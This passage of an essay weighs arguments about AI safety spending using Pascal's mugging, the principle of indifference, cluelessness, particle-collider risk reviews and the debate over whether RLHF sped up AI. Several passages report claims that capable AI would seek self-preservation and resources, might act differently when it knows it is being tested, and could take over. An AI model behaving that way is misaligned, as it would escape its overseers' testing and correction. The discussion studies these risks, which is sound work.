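His point about minute differences is less convincing. Two tickets in a national lottery are obviously more likely to win than one, although both probabilities are tiny. It is hard to compare c and s because the evidence on each side is weak and of a different kind, and nobody knows how to weigh a gospel against a moral argument.

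Duncan's inequality also applies to AI safety work. Larger stakes reduce how much more likely a project must be to help than to backfire, but it must still be more likely to help. The earlier safety project is worth 10 units if it helps and −10 if it backfires. If it costs 1 unit, it is worth funding only if the chance that it helps exceeds the chance that it backfires by more than 0.1, for example 56 per cent against 44. If survival were worth a thousand times as much, any lead above 0.0001 would be enough.

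The mere possibility that safety work backfires is therefore no better an objection to it than the mere possibility of an atheist-loving god is to Pascal. The modest objection can still apply, but a critic has to do what Duncan did and give opposing considerations that are hard to outweigh. Nobody has done this for the crabs, though someone might for the worry that safety research speeds up AI. Even then, the critic would have shown only that the balance is unknown, not that the gains and losses sum to zero.

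## When do opposite possibilities cancel?

Opposite possibilities cancel only if they balance exactly. Nobody has measured the probability of a perverse god or an anti-mugger, so a critic who says they cancel needs a rule for assigning equal probabilities without evidence. The usual one is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when no evidence favors one over another.

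Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates the principle with a coin toss. If someone knows only that the coin is about to be tossed, and has no idea whether it is fair, any probability for heads other than 1/2 would be arbitrary. But the principle applies only when there is evidential symmetry, meaning that the evidence supports heads and tails equally. Someone who had seen the coin land heads on nine of its last ten tosses could not use the principle.

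### Different ways of dividing the possibilities

The principle of indifference has a well-known flaw, which is that it can give the same possibility different probabilities depending on how the alternatives are grouped. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) explains this with an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which. If the three places are counted separately, France gets a probability of 1/3. If Ireland and Great Britain are counted together as the British Isles, France gets 1/2, even though the evidence is the same.

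Norton's second example, a glass of wine mixed with water, avoids the objection that one description is more natural, as someone might say of dividing by countries. We know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the chance that the glass holds more wine than water is 1/3, because ratios from 1/2 to 1 make up a third of the range. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if every value of that ratio is equally likely, the chance of more wine than water is 2/3. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first, so neither is more natural.

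AI safety work has the same problem. The earlier safety project is worth 10 units if it helps and −10 if it backfires. If those are the two possibilities, each gets a probability of 1/2 and the project's expected value is zero. Without learning anything new about safety work, a critic could split "backfires" into "speeds up the technology" and "gives people false confidence". Each of the three possibilities would then get a probability of 1/3, and the expected value would fall to about −3.3 units. A supporter who had also learned nothing new could split "helps" instead and get an expected value of about +3.3.

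Norton concludes that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person should believe "Ireland" and "Ireland or Great Britain" to the same degree, but probabilities allow that only if Great Britain has zero probability. He accepts equal probabilities only when people know enough to pick the right way to divide up the possibilities. If he is right, a critic who pleads complete ignorance about AI can't say that the gains and losses cancel, because the critic has no probabilities to multiply them by.

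### Are all AI futures equally distant?

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press had any real idea what it would bring. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. On this view, existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it ends human civilization or permanently ruins it, is a distant possibility, but so is every other future that people might imagine. Cowen says the fact that it is on a par with those other possibilities shouldn't impress anyone very much.

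The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander isn't sure what Cowen's argument is, so he considers several versions, including an argument from counting.

Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study humans, convert them to a religion, buy some uranium and leave, or kill everybody. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities, only one of them deadly, could put the danger at 1 per cent, then halve it by thinking of another hundred harmless ones. Alexander objects that this assumes the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. In one of his examples, the aliens hand out gingerbread cookies because their religion demands it every 555 galactic years,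 and it is hard to see why that should count as much as "the aliens want to study us".

This is the problem of Keynes's Frenchman again. The probability of an outcome also depends on how many scenarios lead to it. If thirty out of a hundred equally likely scenarios end with everybody dead, the chance of extinction is 30 per cent, even though each scenario has only a 1 per cent chance. Even if Cowen is right that every specific story about AI is improbable, extinction could still be quite likely.

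Another version of the argument relies on how often similar things have happened before. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The history is less clear-cut than he makes it sound. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and he complains that Cowen hasn't given one.

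Alexander's own use of the principle of indifference has a problem. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But if there are three kinds of bloxor and only one is greeblic, the same reasoning could give 1/3. His 33 per cent estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction doesn't come from this rule. He says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot.

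He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who doesn't infer from uncertainty alone that all will be well. Cowen argues that a long period of stability is already ending, that stopping AI isn't a real option, and that more intelligence could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks. Cowen also supports work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. But these arguments go beyond agnosticism, because Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, that includes its benefits.

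Cowen makes a better point when he warns that people tend to grow more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together. This is a reason to trust their estimates less, but it doesn't show that extinction is only as likely as any other future.

### Stories with exact counterparts

Ignorance of the future also makes ordinary good deeds hard to judge. *The Cluelessness Objection* describes a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman. This seemed clearly good, but the woman was an ancestor of Hitler. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nearly all the consequences of our actions are hidden from us in this way. He used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) present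 his argument as saying that if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, but he obviously did, so consequentialism is false.

Greaves shows that even trivial acts have large effects. If she helps an old lady across the road, the timing of both their journeys home changes, which delays or hurries other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child grows up, does different things and has different descendants. These effects are far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

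Greaves points out that so many good and bad effects probably won't balance, even roughly. If someone wins a dollar for every head and loses one for every tail, their expected total is always zero, but their actual total tends to move further from zero as the tosses continue. Its average distance from zero is about 8 dollars after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000.

Greaves's answer to Lenman relies on the expected total. Every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century has an exact, equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her leads to that dictator. Greaves thinks we should give the two stories equal probability. They then add nothing to the expected difference between helping and not helping, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

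Lenman wouldn't accept this, because he rejects the principle of indifference. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle leads to contradictions, but thinks that some restricted version must be true, even if philosophers can't yet state it exactly. Before seeing the evidence, medical statisticians commonly assign probabilities that treat the possibilities evenly. Someone who refused all such assumptions would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about what a test result means. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality as a whole.

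*Consequentialism and Cluelessness* argues that if a rescue seems to save one life, and nobody has offered a good reason to change that estimate, it is reasonable to keep the estimate and ignore the hidden effects. This is a weaker claim than that of Greaves, who thinks it would be irrational to give the opposite possibilities different weights.

Exact counterparts also avoid the trouble with France. If someone splits the story about the dictator into one where he has a moustache and one where he doesn't, the counterpart splits in the same way, so each new story still has a partner. Nobody needs to know how probable each dictator is, only that each is as probable after helping as after not helping.

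Many of the hidden effects of AI safety work are of this kind. A conference on AI safety changes which strangers meet and which children they have, and one of those children might grow up to build a disastrous AI. But not holding the conference might just as easily lead to such a child, so this possibility is no reason to cancel it.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady a simple case. She contrasts it with complex cases, which have three features:

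1. There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act tend to be substantially better.
2. There is some reason to think the same of the other act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Evaluators have fairly good data on how many young children the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they grow up to have children of their own and because parents may have fewer babies when more of their children survive. Suppose the population grows. Some people think the world already has too many people, and others think it has too few. If the first group is right, the harm from a larger population might even exceed the benefit to the children who survive.

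Greaves denies that this case is symmetrical, even though there are reasons on each side and nobody knows which are weightier. The arguments that the world has too many people use different facts, about different things, from the arguments that it has too few. There is also no plausible rule that a claim has a probability of 1/2 whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

Sanjay's suggestion that safety research might accidentally speed up AI is like the bednet case. Supporters of the research expect it to help because people who study a danger often find ways to reduce it. Critics expect harm because the same discoveries may make AI more useful and so encourage companies to build it faster. Neither argument makes sense if "do the research" and "don't do the research" are swapped. Nobody thinks that refusing to do safety research would produce discoveries that speed up the technology,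 for example. The critic therefore has to weigh the two reasons, and can't use the principle of indifference to treat help and harm as equally likely.

Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness, being unable to say which of two acts has the better consequences overall, is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks. Helping the old lady shows why the line is hard to draw. A passer-by who sees the good deed might be inspired to do something kind too. It is possible, but less plausible, that seeing it would make the passer-by crueller. One could also imagine that kindness spreads, people give more to charity, the population grows and some disaster follows. Those links don't have exact counterparts either. So there seem to be some specific reasons on both sides even in this case.

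The objection blurs the line, but the cases still differ. In the old lady's case, a huge number of stories still have exact counterparts and cancel out. A few faint tendencies remain, but a sensible person would ignore them because the benefit to the old lady is so much clearer. When the stakes are enormous, however, even a faint tendency may outweigh everything else, and Pascal's mugger depends on this.

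### The anti-mugger again

Sanjay's anti-mugger is supposed to be the mugger's exact counterpart. That is a fair description before anybody approaches Pascal, when a wizard who will reward him for giving his wallet away is no more likely than one who will reward him for keeping it. But once a stranger promises to reward him for handing it over, Pascal has testimony for the first wizard and none for the second, so the two are no longer exact counterparts.

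Derek Shiller, commenting on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, argues that a promise Pascal has actually heard deserves slightly more weight than one somebody made up, which is enough to break the tie. Some philosophers think that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so a person's saying something is always at least a slight reason to believe it. Shiller allows that this view may be almost certainly wrong, but argues that nobody should be completely certain that it is.

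In Bostrom's version of the story, the mugger's offer has an expected gain of 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one. Suppose that the anti-mugger offers the same reward for refusing and is 98 per cent as probable as the mugger. Refusing then has an expected gain of 98 days, so paying comes out 2 days ahead, which is more than the wallet is worth. If both rewards were a million times larger and the mugger's probability stayed the same, paying would be worthwhile even if the anti-mugger were less probable than the mugger by only just over one part in a hundred million.

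A mugger wants the wallet and would make the promise whether or not it was true, so his words deserve very little weight. They still deserve some, because a wizard who meant to reward people for *keeping* their wallets would be less likely to ask for them. Another commenter suggests that the stranger may be testing Pascal and intend to do the opposite of what he says. That is possible, but nothing in his behaviour supports such a motive. Giving the anti-mugger a larger reward, as Sanjay did, doesn't help either, because the two offers are then no longer counterparts.

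One can refuse the mugger without claiming that anything cancels. A different commenter proposes combining the stranger's figure with one's own initial estimate, and giving each less weight the more uncertain it is:

combined estimate = (E₁/V₁ + E₂/V₂) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

E₁ and E₂ are the two estimates, and V₁ and V₂ are their variances, which measure how uncertain they are. Suppose a mugger asks Pascal for one dollar and promises a trillion in return. Pascal's initial estimate is a loss of one dollar, with a variance of 1. The promise is so doubtful that its typical error is also a trillion dollars, which makes its variance a trillion squared. The combined estimate is still a loss of almost exactly one dollar. This is a sensible way to treat wild claims, but the formula suits errors that follow a bell curve, which makes extremely large values almost impossible, so the mugger would object that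 the formula assumes he is lying.

Shiller adds that the puzzle is most pressing when the reasons on the two sides don't look balanced. Safety work is a better example of this than the mugger, because the reasons for and against it concern things people can investigate.

### How large does the edge have to be?

Suppose that a safety project will change the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one in a million. It will lower the chance with probability 0.5 + e and raise it with probability 0.5 − e, so e measures how far the odds lean towards helping. One millionth of 8 billion is 8,000, and the expected number of lives saved is

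8,000 × (0.5 + e) − 8,000 × (0.5 − e) = 16,000e

If e is exactly zero, the project saves no lives in expectation. If e is 0.05, it has a 55 per cent chance of helping and a 45 per cent chance of hurting, but it still saves 800 lives in expectation, which is a lot for one project.

Some people also count future generations. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a change of one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, and the formula becomes 20 billion × e. Even an e of 0.000001 would then save 20,000 lives in expectation, and an e of −0.000001 would lose as many. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish the two values.

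So far the possible harm has been as large as the possible benefit. Suppose instead that the project raises the danger by two in a million if it backfires and lowers it by one in a million if it works. A 60 per cent chance of helping is then no longer enough, because the expected benefit is 0.6 × 8,000 = 4,800 lives and the expected harm is 0.4 × 16,000 = 6,400, an expected net loss of 1,600.

| Chance that the project helps | Lives saved if harm equals benefit | Lives saved if harm is twice the benefit |
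|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −4,000 |
| 60% | 1,600 | −1,600 |
| 66.7% | 2,667 | 0 |
| 75% | 4,000 | 2,000 |

More generally, if the harm is k times the benefit, the chance of helping must exceed k / (1 + k). A project that could do nine times as much harm as good needs a better than 90 per cent chance of helping. A critic can therefore accept that safety work usually helps and still oppose a particular project, if there is some evidence about how much damage a backfire would do.

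Opposite possibilities cancel when we are equally ignorant about both, because their probabilities and sizes then match, as with the old lady and the dictator. Being unsure whether a project will help or harm usually isn't enough for the possibilities to cancel. When the reasons for expecting help and harm are of different kinds, they would balance exactly only by coincidence, so the project is probably better or worse than doing nothing in expectation, even if nobody can yet say which.

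## Do other imaginable catastrophes weaken the case for AI?

A critic can object that the argument for AI safety work proves too much. If a speculative AI catastrophe deserves attention, then by the same reasoning we should also guard against runaway nanotechnology, an attack by hostile aliens, somebody switching off the computer simulation we might be living in, and any other catastrophe we can imagine.

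In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) answer an extreme version of this charge. They want scientists to take even very small chances of a global catastrophe seriously, which might seem to include the chance that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, since nobody can completely rule that out. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster. The two possibilities cancel, like the stories about the old lady and the dictator. The same goes for the simulation, since nobody has any idea which human policies would make its owners more likely to switch it off.

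Nanotechnology is different because self-copying machines at least suggest how a catastrophe could happen. Someone who takes AI risk seriously should probably agree that it is reasonable to spend a little money to find out whether such machines could get out of control.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that larger dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything, and replies that the objection has little to do with AI because the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny. This reply is good only if those probabilities deserve some trust.

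### Pinker's finite budget

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in an essay adapted from it, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that thinking about doomsday has dangers of its own. He says false alarms can be catastrophic. Fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. People also have limited money, brainpower and capacity for worry. Pinker says adding exotic scenarios to a list that includes climate change and nuclear war can only dilute the urgency of the real threats, especially since people tend to judge a danger by how easily they can picture it.

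Pinker's greatest fear is fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that pessimism caused this attitude, though, and people who work on AI safety are an obvious exception to the pattern.

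He compares the fear of AI to the Y2K panic, when programmers worried that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. But many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either, so most of the repairs were probably unnecessary. Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't gives good evidence about Y2K, but nobody can make that comparison yet for AI much more capable than people.

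Pinker also argues against AI risk itself on two grounds: intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI wouldn't be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) summarizes the usual reply to the first point, which is that a capable AI with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, even if it has no desire for power. The second point assumes that somebody does the testing, which is part of AI safety work. In *Enlightenment Wars*, written a year after the book came out, Pinker adds that an AI that people couldn't engineer to respect their goals wouldn't be "truly intelligent". Such an AI could still be dangerous, whether or not it counts as truly intelligent.

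Pinker describes the exotic scenarios as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but only a minuscule probability is a reason to ignore a danger, since an unknown one is a reason to investigate it. He also says that a stated probability for a rare event in a complex system is essentially a report of somebody's confidence. That is fair, but it also applies to his own confidence that AI is another Y2K. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to decide with only rough expert judgments.

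### What a rival has to offer

Pinker is right that the budget is finite. But even if another catastrophe is more probable, we should move money from AI safety to preventing it only if that would reduce risk more per dollar, or do more good per dollar if the disasters aren't equally bad.

Suppose that disaster A has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and disaster B has a 1 per cent chance. Nobody knows much about preventing A, so $10 million of work removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk. Prevention of B is better understood, and the same money removes one five-hundredth. The expected number of lives saved is

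A: 0.10 × 1/10,000 × 8 billion = 80,000

B: 0.01 × 1/500 × 8 billion = 160,000

B is the better investment, although it is only a tenth as likely. The best projects usually get funded first, however, so later money does less:

| Spending on each disaster | Lives saved from A | Lives saved from B |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Second $10 million | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Third $10 million | 50,000 | 30,000 |

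With $10 million, a donor should fund only B. With $40 million, the donor should split the money evenly, and should then give an extra $10 million to A.

Adding a hundred more disasters to the table wouldn't change this unless work on one of them saved more lives per dollar. Ord and colleagues report an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or 1 in 100 million over a decade. Even if the impact would kill everybody, removing the decade's risk would save only 80 lives in expectation. It would have to cost $10,000 to match the lives saved per dollar by the first $10 million spent on A.

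Pinker's worry about dilution is a separate matter, because people don't calculate how to divide their attention. If talking about AI risk draws effort away from nuclear disarmament, that loss counts against talking about it. But somebody would have to measure the effect, and worrying about one catastrophe could instead make people more interested in others.

### Particle colliders

Two of Pinker's exotic examples, the black hole and the "strangelet", show how scientists can investigate a speculative catastrophe. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the physicist Frank Wilczek seems to have started the strangelet scare while trying to calm people down. He said it wasn't credible that the collider would make black holes,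 but he also discussed strangelets. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", the media were soon full of questions about it.

Wilczek then helped to write the safety review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which considers three mechanisms:

- A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision could then tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
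- A collision might create a strangelet, a lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. It could turn the nuclei it met into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

Jaffe and colleagues reject the black hole scenario on theoretical grounds, because gravity in these collisions is extremely weak. The strangelet scenario requires four things to be true at once. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, the collider must be able to make them, and they must be negatively charged, since positive ones pose no threat. They give reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

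The other main argument comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that often carry far more energy than any collider can provide. They have been striking the Earth, the Moon and each other for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred naturally in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions has destroyed space as we know it, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

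Ellis, Giudice and colleagues make the same argument about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit it. That is equivalent to running the LHC's planned experiments about a hundred thousand times, "and the planet still exists".

The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect. Cosmic rays hit a stationary planet, so whatever they create moves at great speed and may pass straight through, while the LHC's beams collide head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth anyway, and that neutral ones would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser. Both the Earth and those stars still exist.

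Anyone can keep a disaster scenario possible by adding another assumption. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz use observations of stars to limit the danger from strangelets, because a strangelet swept up by a young star would eventually blow it apart. They say one could avoid this limit by supposing that strange matter becomes unstable at about the mass of the Earth, so that it could consume a planet but not a star. This would require the theory's parameters to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹. A critic who invents a god or a demon also needs convenient assumptions, but in the strangelet case we can use physics to judge how improbable those assumptions are.

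### How small is small enough?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accuses the physicists of misunderstanding their own numbers. Dar and colleagues put the chance of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's ten-year run below 2 × 10⁻⁸. With a world population of 6 billion, that bound guarantees only that expected deaths are no more than 120. The most cautious bound from Jaffe and colleagues, about 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

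Jaffe and colleagues at first described even weaker bounds, one of them about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent criticized it. Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates, and that the physicists had separate theoretical reasons for thinking the true risk much smaller. He suggests that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

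Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different problem. The Earth's survival is biased evidence of safety, because even if cosmic disasters destroyed most planets, all observers would live on planets that had survived. They therefore use other evidence, such as the survival of the other planets in the solar system. For the destruction of empty space, which we couldn't see coming, they use the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They conclude that the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² a year.

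*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that Tegmark and Bostrom's argument from the Earth's age works only if a disaster prevents planets from forming as effectively as it destroys existing ones. This isn't true of most of the dangers they discuss. Hostile robots that colonize space, for example, would presumably go to existing planets instead of waiting for new ones to form.

Ord and colleagues draw a more general lesson. A safety report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability we need is then

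P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the overall risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Clever people make mistakes even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

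The calculation is very sensitive to the risk that remains if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is hard to estimate. They think it would be too bold to put that risk below 0.15 per cent for the LHC without a substantial argument, which seems too pessimistic. A mistake in an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, and the other reasons for doubting the disaster would still apply. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray argument don't make it any more likely that RHIC could produce a dangerous strangelet.

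The formula also applies to people who are sure about the risk from AI. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000. If the argument is instead that disaster is 99 per cent likely, the same doubts lower the overall risk to about 89 per cent.

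### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists faced an earlier version of this problem when they asked whether an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction that would burn up the whole atmosphere. The most likely fuel was nitrogen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so they would die out. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

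The physicist Hans Bethe never believed that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus. Yet Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that it needed to be examined in great detail. This is a sensible way to treat a speculative catastrophe that has a proposed mechanism, because once a few people had done the calculation, everyone else could focus on other risks.

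Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent doubts that any real calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. So a precise probability can be less useful than a good argument that doesn't give one.

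Häggström is less reassured, because the report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". He compares it with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which says that the model probably can't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research is needed to fully understand these risks. The physicists' report dates from 1946, although it summarizes earlier calculations, and Häggström writes as though it was finished before the first test in July 1945. The two reports also rest on different evidence, since the physicists had an argument about energy that covered any temperature the air might reach, whereas OpenAI had test results for one model.

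### Is there a cosmic-ray argument for AI?

The cosmic-ray argument is convincing because collisions at higher energies than ours have already happened many times in nature, in places where we would see the damage. We have no comparable evidence about AI more capable than people. The closest natural case is Alexander's example of *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*, which is not reassuring. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound might apply to robots arriving from another star, but they say it doesn't cover disasters that become possible only once somebody has developed a technology. Their examples are nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology, and AI belongs in the same category.

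Companies have released many AI models and none has ended the world, so similar models probably won't either. But this is weaker evidence about more capable models, just as running a collider safely at low energy doesn't show that it is safe at higher energy. Häggström accepts that safety testing seems to have worked so far, but thinks this is mostly because the models haven't been capable enough to put it to a serious test. He argues that no set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

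A theoretical argument could still rule out an AI takeover, as the energy calculation ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Häggström's case for the danger has two main parts. People must be able to build machines, perhaps soon, that are far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, and those machines must end up with goals that conflict with ours. A convincing proof that either is impossible would remove this scenario from the list. Without one, the scenario stays on the list, but we can't infer from this how probable it is.

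*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In a questionnaire, the government asks them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

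The proposal might help weed out bad scenarios, since a detailed story has to fill in steps that a vague fear can leave out. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is also a good idea, because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, as Pinker warns. But underwriters have no experience with an AI that escapes human control, as they do with bombs and contaminated buildings, so their estimates would still depend heavily on judgment.

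### How far apart are the estimates?

The figures for the physical disasters and for AI differ enormously, even after converting them to the same ten-year period:

| Catastrophe | Source | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | People in AI safety whom Brennan asked | Often 10 to 50%, occasionally 99% |
| Human extinction from any cause | Brennan's own figure | About 1% |
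| Large asteroid impact | Experts cited by Ord and colleagues | About 1 in 100 million |
| Strangelet disaster at RHIC | Dar and his co-authors | Below 1 in 50 million |
| Any collider disaster | Tegmark and Bostrom | Below 1 in 100 billion |

The first two rows aren't limited to AI, though AI was the danger that prompted Brennan's question. Häggström puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages but doesn't say over what period. Even Brennan's 1 per cent is a million times the asteroid figure. Someone who thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Brennan was right, and otherwise no risk, would still put the risk at 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the asteroid figure.

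But the asteroid and collider figures come from observations and physical theory, while the others are personal judgments. The gap is therefore good evidence that many people see AI as a different kind of danger from an asteroid, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The estimates in the table differ enough to change how people should spend their money. The example with two disasters assumes that A has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the first $10 million spent on A saves 80,000 lives. It would save 8,000 if the chance were 1 per cent and 400,000 if it were 50 per cent. A becomes a better use of the first $10 million than B once its probability passes 20 per cent, and the table includes estimates both above and below 20 per cent.

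## Can safety research and testing make AI more dangerous?

Sanjay worries that safety researchers might speed up AI by accident. Critics also fear that writing about dangerous AI teaches models to be dangerous, that tests of dangerous abilities cause harm, and that partial safeguards make people careless. Unlike Brennan's scenario of virtuous crabs, each of these fears involves a chain of causes that researchers can partly check.

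### Safety methods that make AI more useful

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, thought that having people judge an AI's actions was the simplest plausible way to make it do what people want. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, but thought researchers would need a working version before they could study its failures and improve on it.

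RLHF could backfire because it makes models more useful. Useful models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more capable models sooner, leaving safety researchers less time to prepare.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano says he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thinks the effect was small because safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thinks other developers would have adopted RLHF eventually.

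A commenter named Oliver found this hard to reconcile with the recent success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only thing separating it from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and he guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT drew attention because ordinary people could easily try it and hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training the model on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

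The two men disagreed less than it first seemed. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano readily accepted that figure. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Oliver thought the extra money would speed things up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go towards building human-level AI.

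The evidence about how much RLHF contributed is poor. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* compared two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that reviewers had rated highly and the other with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was modest, but OpenAI may have changed other things too. A commenter also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed too badly behaved to sell, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was an outsider's guess.

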